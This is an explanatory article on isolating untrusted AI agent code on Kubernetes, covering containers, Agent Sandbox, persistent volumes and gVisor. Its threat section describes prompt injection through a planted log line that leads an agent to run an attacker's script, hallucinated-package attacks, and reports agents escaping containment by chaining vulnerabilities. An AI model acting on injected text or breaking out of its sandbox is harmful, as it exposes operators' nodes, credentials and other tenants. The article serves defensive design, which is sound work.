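# Isolation and persistent state for running untrusted AI agent code on Kubernetes and similar platforms

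## Containers, pods and what agent code needs from them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks an action, carries it out through a software tool and reads the result, until it marks the task as done. Many agents write code in this loop and run it before anyone has read it. At a company with many users, that code usually runs on a machine in a cluster, a group of computers that one orchestration system manages as a single pool. The most widely used orchestration system is Kubernetes, which Google engineers started and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body, now hosts.

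Kubernetes was designed for web services. An organisation's own engineers write and review the code for these services, which run as many identical copies, so losing one copy does little harm. Agent code, by contrast, is unreviewed, and its environment often holds the only copy of a user's unfinished work. An operator needs a stronger boundary than Kubernetes provides by default to run this code safely, and also has to give each agent a name and files that last if the agent is to be useful.

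### What a container separates and what it shares

Programs use the disk and the network card by making requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each request is a system call. A container is a set of ordinary processes running on the host machine's kernel, unlike a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. The container is started from an image that bundles a program with everything it depends on.

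Linux isolates containers with two kernel features, namespaces and control groups (cgroups). Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the process list, network interfaces, file tree and hostname. According to Kubernetes' *Glossary*, cgroups limit and track the CPU, memory, disk and network use of a group of processes.

This isolation is weak because every container on a machine sends its system calls to the same kernel. A bug in how the kernel handles one of those calls can give a process control of the kernel, and the namespaces then offer no protection because the kernel enforces them. Podala Narasimha (2026) concludes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a threat analysis of agents on Kubernetes, that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Containers also mount file systems such as /proc and /sys from the host, and Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* lists this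 as another reason a container is a weaker boundary than a virtual machine. An attacker who escapes gets access to the host and all its processes and files.

Operators can use a seccomp profile to block system calls that a program should not need, and AppArmor or SELinux to restrict which files it can access and which operations it can perform. But the Kubernetes maintainers acknowledge that one set of rules rarely suits every workload in a shared cluster. Choosing rules for agents is harder still because nobody knows in advance which programs an agent will run. For code that may be malicious, the usual advice is to use a separate kernel. Kata Containers runs one in a virtual machine, while gVisor runs one as an ordinary program that handles system calls in place of the host kernel.

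### The Kubernetes vocabulary

The machines in a Kubernetes cluster are called nodes. On each node, a program called the kubelet starts and stops containers. Kubernetes assigns containers to nodes in units called pods. A pod is one or more containers that always run on the same node, share an IP address and can share storage volumes. Most pods hold a single container.

Operators rarely create pods by hand. They store an object in the Kubernetes API that declares what should exist. A controller, which is a program that keeps comparing the declared state with the actual state, then creates or deletes pods until the two match. A Deployment manages interchangeable copies of a pod, called replicas. If it declares five replicas and a node failure takes down two, its controller creates two more on other nodes. A StatefulSet manages copies that are not interchangeable, such as the members of a database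 cluster. Each pod has a numbered name, and its replacement takes over the same name and storage. Developers can also extend the API with their own object types, called custom resources, which usually come with a controller that acts on them. One example is the Sandbox resource, which describes a single stateful pod with a lasting name.

Files that a program writes inside a container normally disappear with the container. A persistent volume claim is a request for storage that exists independently of any pod, so a replacement pod can attach the same volume and find the same files. A Kubernetes Service normally puts one stable address in front of a group of pods and spreads traffic over them. A headless Service has no address of its own but gives each pod behind it a DNS name, so a client can reach a particular pod.

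RuntimeClass, service accounts and NetworkPolicy govern how much a pod can reach, and their defaults suit trusted code:

- RuntimeClass selects the software that runs a pod's containers. A pod that names no class gets the node's default runtime, according to Kubernetes' *Runtime Class*, and on most clusters that means ordinary containers on the shared kernel.
- A service account is the identity a pod presents to the Kubernetes API. As Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains, every pod gets one, and Kubernetes places the account's token in the pod unless the operator turns this off with a setting named automountServiceAccountToken. The default account can do almost nothing with its token. The risk comes from accounts to which somebody has granted more.
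- A NetworkPolicy limits the traffic that may enter or leave a pod. Without one, all traffic may pass in both directions. There is a trap here, which Kubernetes' *Network Policies* points out: the network plugin does the enforcing, and on a cluster whose plugin lacks support the API accepts the policy and nothing happens.

(Kubernetes has namespaces too, unrelated to the Linux feature. A Kubernetes namespace is a named group of API objects, and operators attach permissions, quotas and network rules to it.)

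### Why agent code counts as untrusted

Even an honest operator with honest users cannot be sure what an agent will run. One reason is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text the agent reads. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. Podala Narasimha describes how an attacker could exploit this on a cluster. Suppose the attacker controls one unimportant program and can make it print a line to its log. The line contains an instruction to fetch and run a script. An agent investigating a fault reads the log and runs the script with its own credentials. The attacker can now run code as the agent, without having broken into anything. The instruction could also be placed in a support ticket field or in the description of a tool from an outside supplier.

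An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, because models make mistakes and the agent carries them out. Podala Narasimha counts "benign failure" among the threats, such as a repair loop that restarts a service again and again, or an agent that calls a legitimate scaling tool with the number of production replicas set to zero.

Attackers can exploit models' mistakes about package names. A model may write an install command for a library that does not exist but has a plausible name. An attacker who has noticed which names models tend to invent can register one in a public package index and fill it with malware, and the next agent to make the same mistake installs it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on sandboxing coding agents on macOS, lists this with prompt injection and data theft as a known weakness of agents.

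Finally, a capable model may go past the limits its operator set in order to complete its task. In 2026, agents at AI companies escaped the environments meant to contain them and got into other organisations' systems. Prasakis recounts that OpenAI's agents did this by finding and exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities.

Which of these has happened hardly matters for the design of a platform. Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside its sandbox, whatever turned it hostile. Podala Narasimha does the same, arguing that the model "is not a security boundary" because training, system prompts and input filters make misbehaviour less likely but can't rule it out, and attackers can search for their gaps. The paper supports this with worked attack scenarios but reports no measured attack rates. However, the argument doesn't depend on a high rate. If one session in a hundred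 thousand went wrong, a platform with a million sessions a day would have ten bad ones daily, and its operators would not know in advance which ten.

Acting on this assumption reduces performance. The Kubernetes maintainers present the choice of runtime as a balance between performance and security, and an operator who puts a virtual machine around every agent accepts the overhead even in the great majority of sessions, where nothing goes wrong.

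Once the operator grants that the code may be hostile, there are four things to protect:

- The node: its kernel, its files, and the kubelet with its permissions.
- Other tenants, meaning the other users, teams or customers whose work shares the cluster. A hostile pod can reach them over the network, since by default every pod may connect to every other, or by way of the node after an escape. Giving each tenant separate nodes helps only in part, because a skilled attacker can use the kubelet's permissions to move on to other nodes. Google Cloud tells its customers that Kubernetes cannot guarantee perfectly secure isolation between tenants, and gives the example of keeping outside code off nodes that process sensitive data.
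- Credentials: the service account token, cloud keys, passwords for the user's code repositories. Stealing these takes no escape at all. Code in the pod reads the file and either uses the credential or sends it away.
- The agent's own later sessions. Files and notes outlast the task that produced them, so an injected instruction that the agent saves today returns as input tomorrow.

Podala Narasimha recommends discarding each sandbox after its session to avoid contaminating later sessions. This conflicts with much of the engineering for agents on Kubernetes, which aims to preserve state so that a user can come back a week later and find everything in place.

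### One copy, mostly idle

In a March 2026 post, the Kubernetes project described agents as typically "isolated, stateful, singleton workloads". Each user or task has one environment, and a second would be useless because it would lack the cloned repositories, installed packages and intermediate results that the first has accumulated. The environment may also sit idle for hours between tasks. In *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, Royal and Hockin (2026) report the same pattern of short bursts of activity and longer pauses among users of Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed Kubernetes service.

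A Kubernetes pod's specification can request an amount of CPU and memory, and the scheduler places the pod on a node with that much unreserved. The pod holds this reservation for as long as it runs, even when idle. If an agent reserves one processor core and works for three minutes in every hour, the reservation goes unused 95% of the time. Stopping the pod frees the core, but the next request then has to wait for a new pod, which takes about a second according to the Kubernetes project. This delay goes unnoticed when a new version of a web service rolls out, but a person in conversation with an agent may well notice it, and an agent that needs a fresh environment for each of fifty small steps spends about 50 seconds waiting.

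Some agents do work in that second way. Google's launch announcement for Agent Sandbox, *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025), described agents that make calls in quick succession to check a file or run a calculation, each in a new sandbox, and customers who want tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Half a year later, Royal and Hockin wrote of workloads growing to tens or hundreds of millions of instances. Both figures come from a vendor describing demand for its own product, so they are better evidence of the designers' goals than of present use.

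The project overview, Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, lists cloud development environments, Jupyter notebooks, build machines and small databases as workloads with the same needs as AI agents.

### The baseline: a pod, or a StatefulSet of one

The simplest way to host an agent is an ordinary pod. It has its own IP address, resource limits and the separation that Linux namespaces provide, and if its container crashes, the kubelet can restart the container in the same pod with the volumes intact. However, Kubernetes' *Pods* describes pods as "relatively ephemeral, disposable entities". A pod stays on its node until it finishes, somebody deletes it, the node runs short of resources and evicts it, or the node fails. After that, a pod without a controller is not replaced. A Deployment creates a replacement, but it has a new name and lacks the files the old pod kept in its container.

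Before Agent Sandbox, the usual way around this was a StatefulSet of size one. For an agent called agent-42, the operator creates a headless Service, then a StatefulSet named agent-42 with one replica and a template for a volume claim. The StatefulSet controller creates the claim and a pod named agent-42-0, which gets a DNS name made from the pod name, the Service name and the Kubernetes namespace. If the node dies, the replacement pod keeps the name agent-42-0, and the cluster attaches the old volume to the new node. The IP address may differ, as Google Cloud's *About StatefulSets in GKE* warns, so clients have to use the DNS name. If a client looks up that name before the pod exists, lookups may keep failing for a while after the pod is created, because the usual DNS server in Kubernetes caches answers for 30 seconds.

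The workaround gives an agent a stable name and persistent files. It also allows a crude form of suspension. When the operator sets the number of replicas to zero, the pod stops but its volume claim remains, because StatefulSets keep their volumes by default. Setting the number back to one restarts the agent with its files, but everything it held in memory is lost, including running processes and the variables of an open Python session. The operator also has to build the software that detects when an agent is idle, wakes it when a request arrives, and deletes it when its allotted time ends.

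The default that makes suspension possible also leaves a volume to clean up for every deleted agent, unless the operator sets a different retention policy. According to Kubernetes' *StatefulSets*, if a faulty new configuration keeps a pod from ever becoming ready, somebody must restore the old configuration and also delete the stuck pod. This is much more of a nuisance with thousands of agents, each in its own StatefulSet, than with one database.

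The Kubernetes project calls managing a StatefulSet, a Service and a PersistentVolumeClaim for each agent at scale "an operational nightmare". It wrote this while introducing an alternative and published no measurements, but the number of objects supports the description. Ten thousand agents would require thirty thousand objects, not counting the pods and volumes.

A StatefulSet does not strengthen the isolation boundary around its pod. By default, the pod runs on the shared kernel like any other, with a mounted token and unrestricted network access. An operator can change each of these in the pod template, for example by naming a RuntimeClass for gVisor. Agent Sandbox does not supply its own boundary either. The Kubernetes overview describes it as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor and Kata Containers. Any comparison with the baseline therefore has to separate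 what the Sandbox resource adds to pod lifecycle management from the security that the chosen runtime adds.

Google announced Agent Sandbox on 11 November 2025 as a subproject of SIG Apps, the Kubernetes special interest group for running applications. On 20 May 2026 Google made its managed version on GKE generally available. Royal and Hockin reported that the number of sandboxes on GKE had grown more than sixteenfold in under five months, but did not give the starting number. The same announcement introduced Agent Substrate, a separate project for packing very large numbers of mostly idle agents onto fewer pods. In October 2026 the CNCF accepted Agent Substrate and gVisor into its entry tier for young projects, which is also called Sandbox. On 5 November *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026) announced version 1.0 of Agent Substrate and its general availability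 on GKE. Agent Sandbox has reached version 1.0.2, though its API is still in beta.

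## How one agent gets a lasting name, lasting files and a managed life

The Sandbox resource combines in one object what an operator would otherwise assemble from a StatefulSet, a Service and a volume claim. The installation commands in Agent Sandbox's *Overview* still use release 1.0.2, but Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* uses 1.0.6. The API is versioned separately, and v1beta1 replaced v1alpha1 in June 2026. The maintainers renamed some fields in that change, so manifests copied from older guides may no longer work.

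### From manifest to running pod

A manifest is a text file that declares a Kubernetes object. This one declares an agent named agent-42 with ten gigabytes of storage mounted at /workspace:

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: agent-42
spec:
  service: true
  operatingMode: Running
  failedPodPolicy: Recreate
  shutdownTime: "2026-12-18T18:00:00Z"
  shutdownPolicy: Retain
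  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      containers:
      - name: agent
        image: registry.example.com/agent:1.0
        volumeMounts:
        - name: workspace
          mountPath: /workspace
  volumeClaimTemplates:
  - metadata:
      name: workspace
    spec:
      accessModes: ["ReadWriteOnce"]
      resources:
        requests:
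          storage: 10Gi
```

A name and a pod template with one container image would be enough to start a pod. The line `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps a Kubernetes credential out of the pod, which the controller does not do by itself for a Sandbox that an operator creates directly. After the operator submits the file, the following happens:

1. The API server checks the manifest against the resource's validation rules and stores the object. Nothing runs yet.
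2. The Sandbox controller notices the new object and creates a volume claim for each entry in `volumeClaimTemplates`.
3. The controller creates a pod named agent-42 from `podTemplate` and adds the claim to the pod's volumes. Because `service` is true, it also creates a headless Service.
4. Ordinary Kubernetes machinery takes over. The scheduler picks a node, the storage driver attaches the disk, and the kubelet starts the container through the runtime that `runtimeClassName` selects.
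5. The controller copies the pod's IP address and node name into the Sandbox's status, and sets a condition named Ready to true once the pod is up.

After that, the controller keeps watching and creates a new pod if the old one disappears. According to Agent Sandbox's API reference, changes to the labels and annotations in the pod template reach the running pod, but any other change takes effect only when the controller next creates a pod. If the operator changes the image to fix a security hole, agent-42 keeps running the old image until somebody suspends and resumes it or deletes its pod, whereas a Deployment would start replacing its pod straight away. This protects work in progress, but an operator with thousands of long-running agents has to plan restarts, or some of them will run unpatched for weeks. The agent may also resume under a newer image than the one that produced its files,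 perhaps with a different Python version.

### When the name leads somewhere

Each new pod gets a new IP address and may run on a different node. The name agent-42 stays the same because it belongs to the Sandbox object, and the controller gives it to every pod it creates for that object. Inside the container, the name is the machine's hostname. This does not guarantee that others can reach the agent under that name.

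In its March post, the Kubernetes project promised every Sandbox a stable hostname and network identity, so that agents can "discover and communicate with each other seamlessly". The Agent Sandbox maintainers' *Overview* shows a manifest with only a name and an image, and tells readers to connect to the hostname my-sandbox. That made sense while the controller created a headless Service for every Sandbox. In release 0.4.6, in May 2026, the maintainers stopped creating these Services for new Sandboxes because thousands of them put too much load on the cluster's DNS server and on kube-proxy, the program on each node that keeps track of Services. Under the current API, the manifest from the *Overview* starts a pod that has a hostname but no DNS record through which other programs can find it.

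Without a Service, a client can read the pod's current IP address from the Sandbox's status and connect to it. The project also supplies the Sandbox Router, an HTTP proxy that forwards a request to the pod address given in a header. The Python client library uses this route when it can, but falls back to the Service if it lacks permission to look up addresses. A new Sandbox has a Service only if someone requested one.

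Setting `service: true` gives the agent a DNS name that stays the same from one pod to the next, but the agent can't always be reached through it. Just after creation, the DNS record may not resolve reliably, so in one of the Kubernetes project's examples, a dispatcher that hands work to new sandboxes connects to the pod's IP address instead. While the Sandbox is suspended, the name has no address to resolve to because there is no pod, and after expiry the Service is gone too. Even when the name resolves, a NetworkPolicy can drop the traffic, and sandboxes made from a template come under such a policy by default.

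The project's documentation is inconsistent about whether an incoming connection can resume a suspended agent. Agent Sandbox's *Documentation*, the home page of the manual, lists automatic resumption on incoming connections as an existing feature. The *Overview* lists it as one of the maintainers' goals, and the v1beta1 reference has no field for it. It is safer to assume that connections to a suspended agent will fail until some program sets `operatingMode` back to `Running`.

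### A name is not a credential

DNS gives a client an address to send requests to, but it gives the receiving service no evidence of who sent them. If a code repository accepts any request with "agent-42" in a header, any pod that can reach the repository can impersonate the agent by writing that header, including a pod that runs hostile code. To prove its identity, the agent needs a credential that only it holds and that the receiver can check, such as a service account token.

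An AWS Labs blueprint for running agents in a Kubernetes Sandbox keeps the Sandbox's name separate from the agent's permissions. The agent calls Amazon's model service with credentials it gets through IRSA, an AWS feature that exchanges a service account token for cloud credentials. The permissions are attached to the service account, so an operator could rename the Sandbox without changing them, and two Sandboxes that share a service account have the same permissions whatever their names.

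When the Agent Sandbox controller finds a pod, Service or volume claim that has no owner but matches a Sandbox, it can adopt that object instead of creating a new one. This helps when an operator deletes a Sandbox and later recreates it. The v1beta1 release notes describe a "critical vulnerability" in this process, which they call resource hijacking. Presumably, someone with permission to create objects in the same Kubernetes namespace could create a pod with the name a future Sandbox would use, and the controller would then treat that pod as the Sandbox's own. The controller now adopts an object only if it has the label `agents.x-k8s.io/adoptable: "true"`.

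A new agent can also have the same name as a deleted one. If an operator deletes agent-42 and creates a new Sandbox with that name, Kubernetes gives the new object a different unique identifier (UID), but a client that identifies the agent only by name will not detect the change. The maintainers say they are exploring separate identities for the sandbox and its user.

### What the volume keeps

The controller names each claim after its template and the Sandbox, so agent-42's claim is workspace-agent-42. When it creates a replacement pod, it attaches the same claim again. Agent Sandbox's *volumeClaimTemplates* describes how to test this by writing a file to the mounted directory, deleting the pod, waiting for the controller to create another and reading the file back.

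The behaviour matches a StatefulSet's for creation and reattachment but not for deletion, although that guide describes it as identical. Kubernetes keeps a StatefulSet's claims by default when somebody deletes the StatefulSet, but it deletes a Sandbox's claims along with the Sandbox, which owns them. Agent Sandbox's example for Pi, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, says that the claims remain after the Sandbox is deleted and gives a second command for removing them. The project's API reference and Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* both say that the claims are deleted too. An operator who believed the example could delete a Sandbox to save money and lose the user's work.

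Google Cloud's guide describes a safer arrangement for files that must outlive the Sandbox. The operator creates the claim separately, under a predictable name such as pvc-agent-1, and lists it in the pod template's volumes. The Sandbox does not own this claim, so when the operator deletes the Sandbox at the end of a session, the disk detaches and the claim remains. A new Sandbox that refers to the same claim has access to the same files. As with a StatefulSet, the operator has to delete the claim when the user leaves for good.

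The volume holds only what the agent writes below the mount path. Suppose agent-42 clones a repository into /workspace, installs a compiler with the system's package manager, loads a large table into a Python session and starts a web server. The package manager puts the compiler under /usr, outside the volume. When a new pod starts from the image, the repository is still there, but the compiler, the table in memory and the web server process are gone.

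The manual's home page goes further than this, describing "installed packages, files, and in-progress work" as preserved without any effort by the application. For packages, this is true only if they are on the volume, for example in a Python virtual environment under /workspace or in a project's node_modules directory. The Pi example mounts two volume claims, one for the code and another at /root/.pi/agent, where Pi keeps its settings and session records. With only the first, the user's code would survive a restart but Pi's sessions would not. The operator can't solve this by mounting one empty volume over the whole file system, because a mounted volume hides whatever the image has at that path.

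### Where the disk can go

A claim needs a StorageClass, which defines the kind of disk the cluster creates. Most managed clusters have a default. On a cluster without one, a claim that names no class stays pending and the agent never starts.

Block storage, the usual choice, also ties the agent to a location. The guide *persistent volumes* shows a sample GKE disk restricted to nodes in one zone (one of a cloud region's separate data centre locations). If that zone fails or has no free capacity, the agent has to wait, even if another zone has idle nodes.

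Google Cloud says that attaching the disk also adds several seconds to the roughly one second that a pod needs to start. The delay recurs whenever the agent resumes on a node that does not yet have the disk. Starting pods in advance is not enough to avoid the delay for an existing workspace, because Kubernetes cannot attach another persistent volume to a running pod without restarting it. A storage example from the Kubernetes project works around this by mounting storage from one large shared volume into the pod after it has started. Google Cloud says that starting in under a second with a user's own files requires custom scripts and a privileged DaemonSet, which runs a pod with broad access to the host on every node. Kubernetes also cannot enforce a storage quota for each agent on the shared volume, so one agent could fill it and stop the others from working.

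A volume's access mode determines which nodes or pods can use it at the same time. ReadWriteOnce, as in the manifest above, allows one node to mount the volume for reading and writing. Two pods on that node can share the volume if both refer to its claim, although Google Cloud describes it as a private workspace for one agent. ReadWriteOncePod limits the volume to one pod. ReadWriteMany lets agents on several nodes work in the same directory, but it requires a network file system or something that imitates one. A Kubernetes example mounts a cloud storage bucket in this way. Google Cloud also suggests giving many agents one shared, read-only copy of a large dataset and giving each agent a separate writable directory.

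An operator can also copy a workspace by taking a VolumeSnapshot, which is a saved copy of a disk's contents, and creating new claims from it. Google Cloud recommends this for parallel experiments. For example, the operator can snapshot agent-42's disk once, create five claims from the snapshot and start five Sandboxes that begin with the same files and then diverge. The snapshot contains no processes or memory, so each Sandbox starts its programs afresh.

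### Suspending, expiring and failing

The `operatingMode` field can be `Running` or `Suspended`. When an operator or a program sets it to `Suspended`, the controller terminates the pod but keeps the Sandbox object and its volumes. It also clears the IP address and node name from the status and reports progress in a condition named `Suspended`. Suspending frees the processor and memory reserved on the node, but the customer still pays for the disk. Setting the field to `Running` makes the controller create a new pod from the current template and attach the old volumes.

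To the agent, this is like a reboot with the data disk intact, because the container's start command runs from the beginning. The Kubernetes post from March describes idle environments that "resume exactly where they left off", but that is true only if the agent writes everything it needs to its volume and reads it back at startup. A coding agent that saves its conversation and plan after every step comes close, while a data analyst's agent with forty variables in a Python session would lose them.

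To continue a pod from where it stopped, the platform must also save its memory in a snapshot, a separate mechanism that the Sandbox's own fields do not provide. When Agent Sandbox's maintainers announced suspend and resume for the Python client library in May 2026, they said it used GKE's pod snapshots. "Resume" can therefore mean rebooting on one cluster and continuing from where the pod stopped on another, so an operator should find out which applies before promising users anything.

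Even a perfect copy of an agent's memory may lack a record of what the agent did in other systems. Fussell (2026), in *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run*, describes an agent that handles customer refunds by looking up the transaction, calling a fraud-checking service and asking the customer a question. If such an agent sends a payment and fails before recording it, the restored environment has no trace of the payment and the agent may send it again. Fussell's remedy is durable execution, in which a separate system logs each completed step and skips it after a restart. Fussell co-founded Diagrid, which sells this kind of software, but the problem is real, because a Sandbox preserves files and the payment happened in somebody else's system.

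`shutdownTime` sets when a Sandbox expires. The controller then deletes the pod and any Service, and `shutdownPolicy` determines whether the Sandbox object is kept. Under `Retain`, the default, the object and its volume claims remain, and the object's status gives the reason SandboxExpired. Under `Delete`, the object and the volume claims it owns are deleted, along with the agent's files.

The shutdown time is a fixed date and hour, so the agent in the manifest above stops at 18:00 on 18 December even if it is halfway through a task. An idle timeout requires another program to watch for activity and keep postponing the shutdown time. Under `Retain`, operators keep paying for the disks of expired Sandboxes until they delete those Sandboxes.

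`failedPodPolicy` controls what happens to failed pods. Kubernetes marks a pod as Failed when its containers have stopped for good and at least one ended in an error, or when a node short of memory evicts it. The pod object remains in the API, so the controller does not treat it as missing. By default (`Retain`), the controller leaves the failed pod in place and marks the Sandbox as finished. This suits a sandbox that runs a single job, whose caller wants to see how the job ended. With a long-lived agent, however, a brief memory shortage on the node can stop the agent indefinitely.

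With `Recreate`, the controller deletes the failed pod and creates another with the same name and volumes. If an agent fails every time it starts, replacing it instantly would flood the API server with requests, so the controller waits between attempts. The wait starts at 5 seconds and doubles each time, up to a maximum of 300 seconds. It resets to 5 seconds after a replacement has run for ten minutes without interruption. Restarting the controller also resets the wait, because the controller keeps its count of attempts only in memory.

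Not every distribution has these fields. Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox CRDs*, the field list for its managed version, still has the older `replicas` where v1beta1 has `operatingMode`, and lacks `service` and `failedPodPolicy`. In July 2026, Red Hat described suspend and resume as a future addition to its build. A manifest written for the upstream project may need changes to work on either.

### One agent, six events

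The table shows how six events affect agent-42 under each of three controllers. The Deployment and the StatefulSet each run one replica. The StatefulSet has the usual headless Service and the default retention policy, and the Deployment uses a volume claim that the operator created separately. The Sandbox uses the settings in the manifest unless a cell names a different one. "Address" means the pod's IP address, and "other files" are those outside the volume.

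| Event | Deployment | StatefulSet of one | Sandbox | Other files and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The container crashes | Name, address and volume survive | Name, address and volume survive | Name, address and volume survive | Lost |
| The pod fails, for example by eviction | New name and address; volume survives | Same name, new address; volume survives | `Recreate`: same name, new address; volume survives. `Retain` (default): no new pod; volume survives | Lost |
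| The node is lost | New name and address; volume survives | Same name, new address; volume survives | Same name, new address; volume survives | Lost |
| Suspend and resume | New name and address; volume survives | Same name, new address; volume survives | Same name, new address; volume survives | Lost, unless the platform saved a memory snapshot |
| Expiry | No such feature | No such feature | `Retain`: object name and volume survive, with no pod. `Delete`: nothing survives | Lost |
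| Somebody deletes the controlling object | Volume survives | Volume survives | Nothing survives | Lost |

A container crash is the mildest of these because the pod remains. A restart in place keeps the pod's UID, network namespace and IP address. The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-5532* notes this for restarting all of a pod's containers together. Files outside the volume are still lost because the new container starts from the image.

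Recovering from node loss takes longer than the table suggests. By default, Kubernetes waits about five minutes before it gives up on pods on an unreachable node. A Sandbox's replacement pod has the same name as the old one, and two pods in a namespace cannot share a name. The old pod's object must therefore disappear from the API first, as it must with a StatefulSet. This wait helps protect the agent's disk, because a node cut off by a network fault may still be running, and two copies of the agent writing to one disk could corrupt it. A Deployment can create its replacement sooner because the name differs, but that pod may have to wait for a disk that is still attached to the old node.

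The volume survives the loss of a node only if it is a network disk. Some clusters, including the local ones developers use for testing, keep volumes on the node's own disk, and those are lost with the node.

### Is a StatefulSet of one enough?

According to the table, a Sandbox keeps almost nothing that a StatefulSet with one replica would lose. Both keep the name and the volume but lose memory and all other files. The StatefulSet does better when a node evicts the pod, because its controller replaces failed pods without a special setting. StatefulSets are also part of every Kubernetes cluster, and their API has been stable for years. Agent Sandbox, by contrast, changed its default for Services and replaced its suspension field within about a month, and the release candidate that introduced v1beta1 could not yet migrate existing objects from the older API.

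Existing Kubernetes resources can also provide these features. KubeOpenCode, a platform for coding agents, runs each agent in an ordinary Deployment. To suspend an agent, it scales the Deployment to zero and keeps the volume claims and the Service. Tasks for a suspended agent wait in a queue. The platform does not suspend an agent in the middle of a task, a safeguard that the Sandbox's `operatingMode` lacks. An optional standby mode suspends and resumes agents automatically. An ordinary Service in front of the Deployment's single pod also provides a fixed virtual IP address, which a headless Service does not.

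But KubeOpenCode did this by defining its own custom resource, called Agent, and writing a controller for it. This weakens the objection, since an operator who builds on StatefulSets has to write such software too. Each team that does so ends up with its own design, and tools written for one do not work with another. A common API lets other projects skip that work. Red Hat gives the example of NVIDIA OpenShell, which can let Agent Sandbox create and manage its pods.

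A Sandbox also accepts a pod that runs once and stops, whereas the older Deployment and StatefulSet controllers require containers to restart whenever they exit, because they exist to keep services running. The same Sandbox resource can therefore serve a month-long coding assistant or a twenty-second test.

Sandboxes save a modest number of objects. Ten thousand Sandboxes without Services make twenty thousand objects, counting their claims, while the StatefulSet workaround makes thirty thousand. An operator could reduce the workaround's total to nearly the same level by letting many StatefulSets share one headless Service. Using Sandboxes does simplify the manual work, since one manifest creates the whole set of objects and one command removes it.

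That one command is also the largest new risk. Under the default settings, mistakenly deleting a Sandbox destroys the workspace, while the same mistake with a StatefulSet only makes the user wait. Uninstalling the software is also dangerous, as the maintainers warn that removing the Sandbox resource definition from a cluster deletes every Sandbox in it. Since Sandboxes own the claims made from their templates, the agents' files would be deleted too. Operators who keep valuable work in Sandboxes should create the claims separately or take regular disk snapshots.

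A StatefulSet with one replica is enough for a few dozen long-lived agents whose users can tolerate a restart, and an operator who already runs them that way has little reason to switch. A Sandbox becomes more useful as agents become more numerous and shorter-lived, because the operator then has to create, expire and clean up thousands of them a day. It is most useful to operators who also want environments ready before a request arrives, because Agent Sandbox builds its warm pools from Sandboxes and a StatefulSet has no equivalent.

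## Putting a second kernel between the code and the node

Agent Sandbox leaves isolation to the runtime that starts the pod, so the strength of the boundary around an agent's code depends on the one line in the pod template that selects that runtime.

### How a pod gets its runtime

That line is `runtimeClassName`. It refers to a RuntimeClass, an object that an administrator creates once for the whole cluster. One for Kata Containers might look like this:

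```yaml
apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
metadata:
  name: kata-fc
handler: kata-fc
overhead:
  podFixed:
    memory: "120Mi"
    cpu: "250m"
scheduling:
  nodeSelector:
    example.com/runtime: kata
```

The `handler` field names a runtime configured in containerd, the program that manages containers on most Kubernetes nodes. The `overhead` field declares the resources the runtime needs beyond those the containers need, here 120 MiB of memory and a quarter of a processor core. The `nodeSelector` restricts pods of this class to nodes that have the runtime.

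If agent-42's pod template names this class, the hand-off goes as follows:

1. The Sandbox controller copies the line into the pod it creates, like the rest of the template.
2. The API server adds the class's overhead and node selector to the pod.
3. The scheduler picks a matching node with enough unreserved capacity for the containers and the overhead together.
4. The kubelet passes the handler's name to containerd, which starts the runtime: runc for an ordinary container, runsc for gVisor, or Kata's own runtime for a virtual machine.

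The agent's image stays the same in all three cases. If the node lacks the named runtime, the pod does not start. Forgetting the line is more dangerous, because on most clusters the pod then starts as an ordinary container without warning. An administrator can prevent this with an admission rule that rejects pods that omit it.

Class names also differ between providers. GKE uses `gvisor`, OpenShift uses `kata`, and Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) uses `kata-vm-isolation`, which some newer Microsoft documentation calls `kata-mshv-vm-isolation`. Comparing the kernel version inside the pod with the node's is a simple way to check whether the pod has a separate kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) recorded these versions for five sandbox products on one physical server. The ordinary container reported the server's kernel, 6.8.0-100-generic. gVisor reported 4.19.0-gvisor,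 and each of the three microVM products reported its guest kernel's version.

### A file read in an ordinary container

Suppose agent-42 runs a Python script that reads /workspace/data.csv. Python makes an openat system call with the file's path, then one or more read calls to get the contents.

In an ordinary container, both calls go straight to the node's kernel. If the pod has a seccomp profile, the kernel first runs that filter, a small program that checks the call's number and arguments. The filter can block openat altogether, but it can't allow one path and block another, because it receives only the path's memory address. The kernel then looks up the path in the container's file tree, checks the file's permissions and any AppArmor or SELinux rules, and copies the data to Python.

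Two other mechanisms limit what a process with root privileges in the container can do. Linux divides root's powers into 41 capabilities, such as changing network settings, and runtimes normally drop most of them. A user namespace maps root in the container to an unprivileged user on the node, so a process that escapes has few rights there. Kubernetes creates a user namespace only if the pod sets `hostUsers` to false, and it applies a seccomp profile only if the pod or the kubelet's configuration requests one.

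These restrictions are worth having. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security research, cites an analysis in which 50 of 88 common exploits (56.82%) breached containers with default settings. The same analysis found capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access rules such as AppArmor's more effective against privilege escalation than namespaces and cgroups. But Docker's default seccomp profile allows 361 system calls unconditionally, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, and each call runs code in the node's kernel.

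They also counted about 3,500 kernel entries in the public catalogue of security flaws (CVEs) for the 24 months to 20 May 2026, though code in a pod can reach only some of those flaws. The five sandbox engines they studied had 11 in total.

### The same read under gVisor

gVisor's main component, the Sentry, is a program in Google's language Go that implements Linux system calls itself. The agent's code still runs directly on the processor, and gVisor intervenes only when that code makes a system call.

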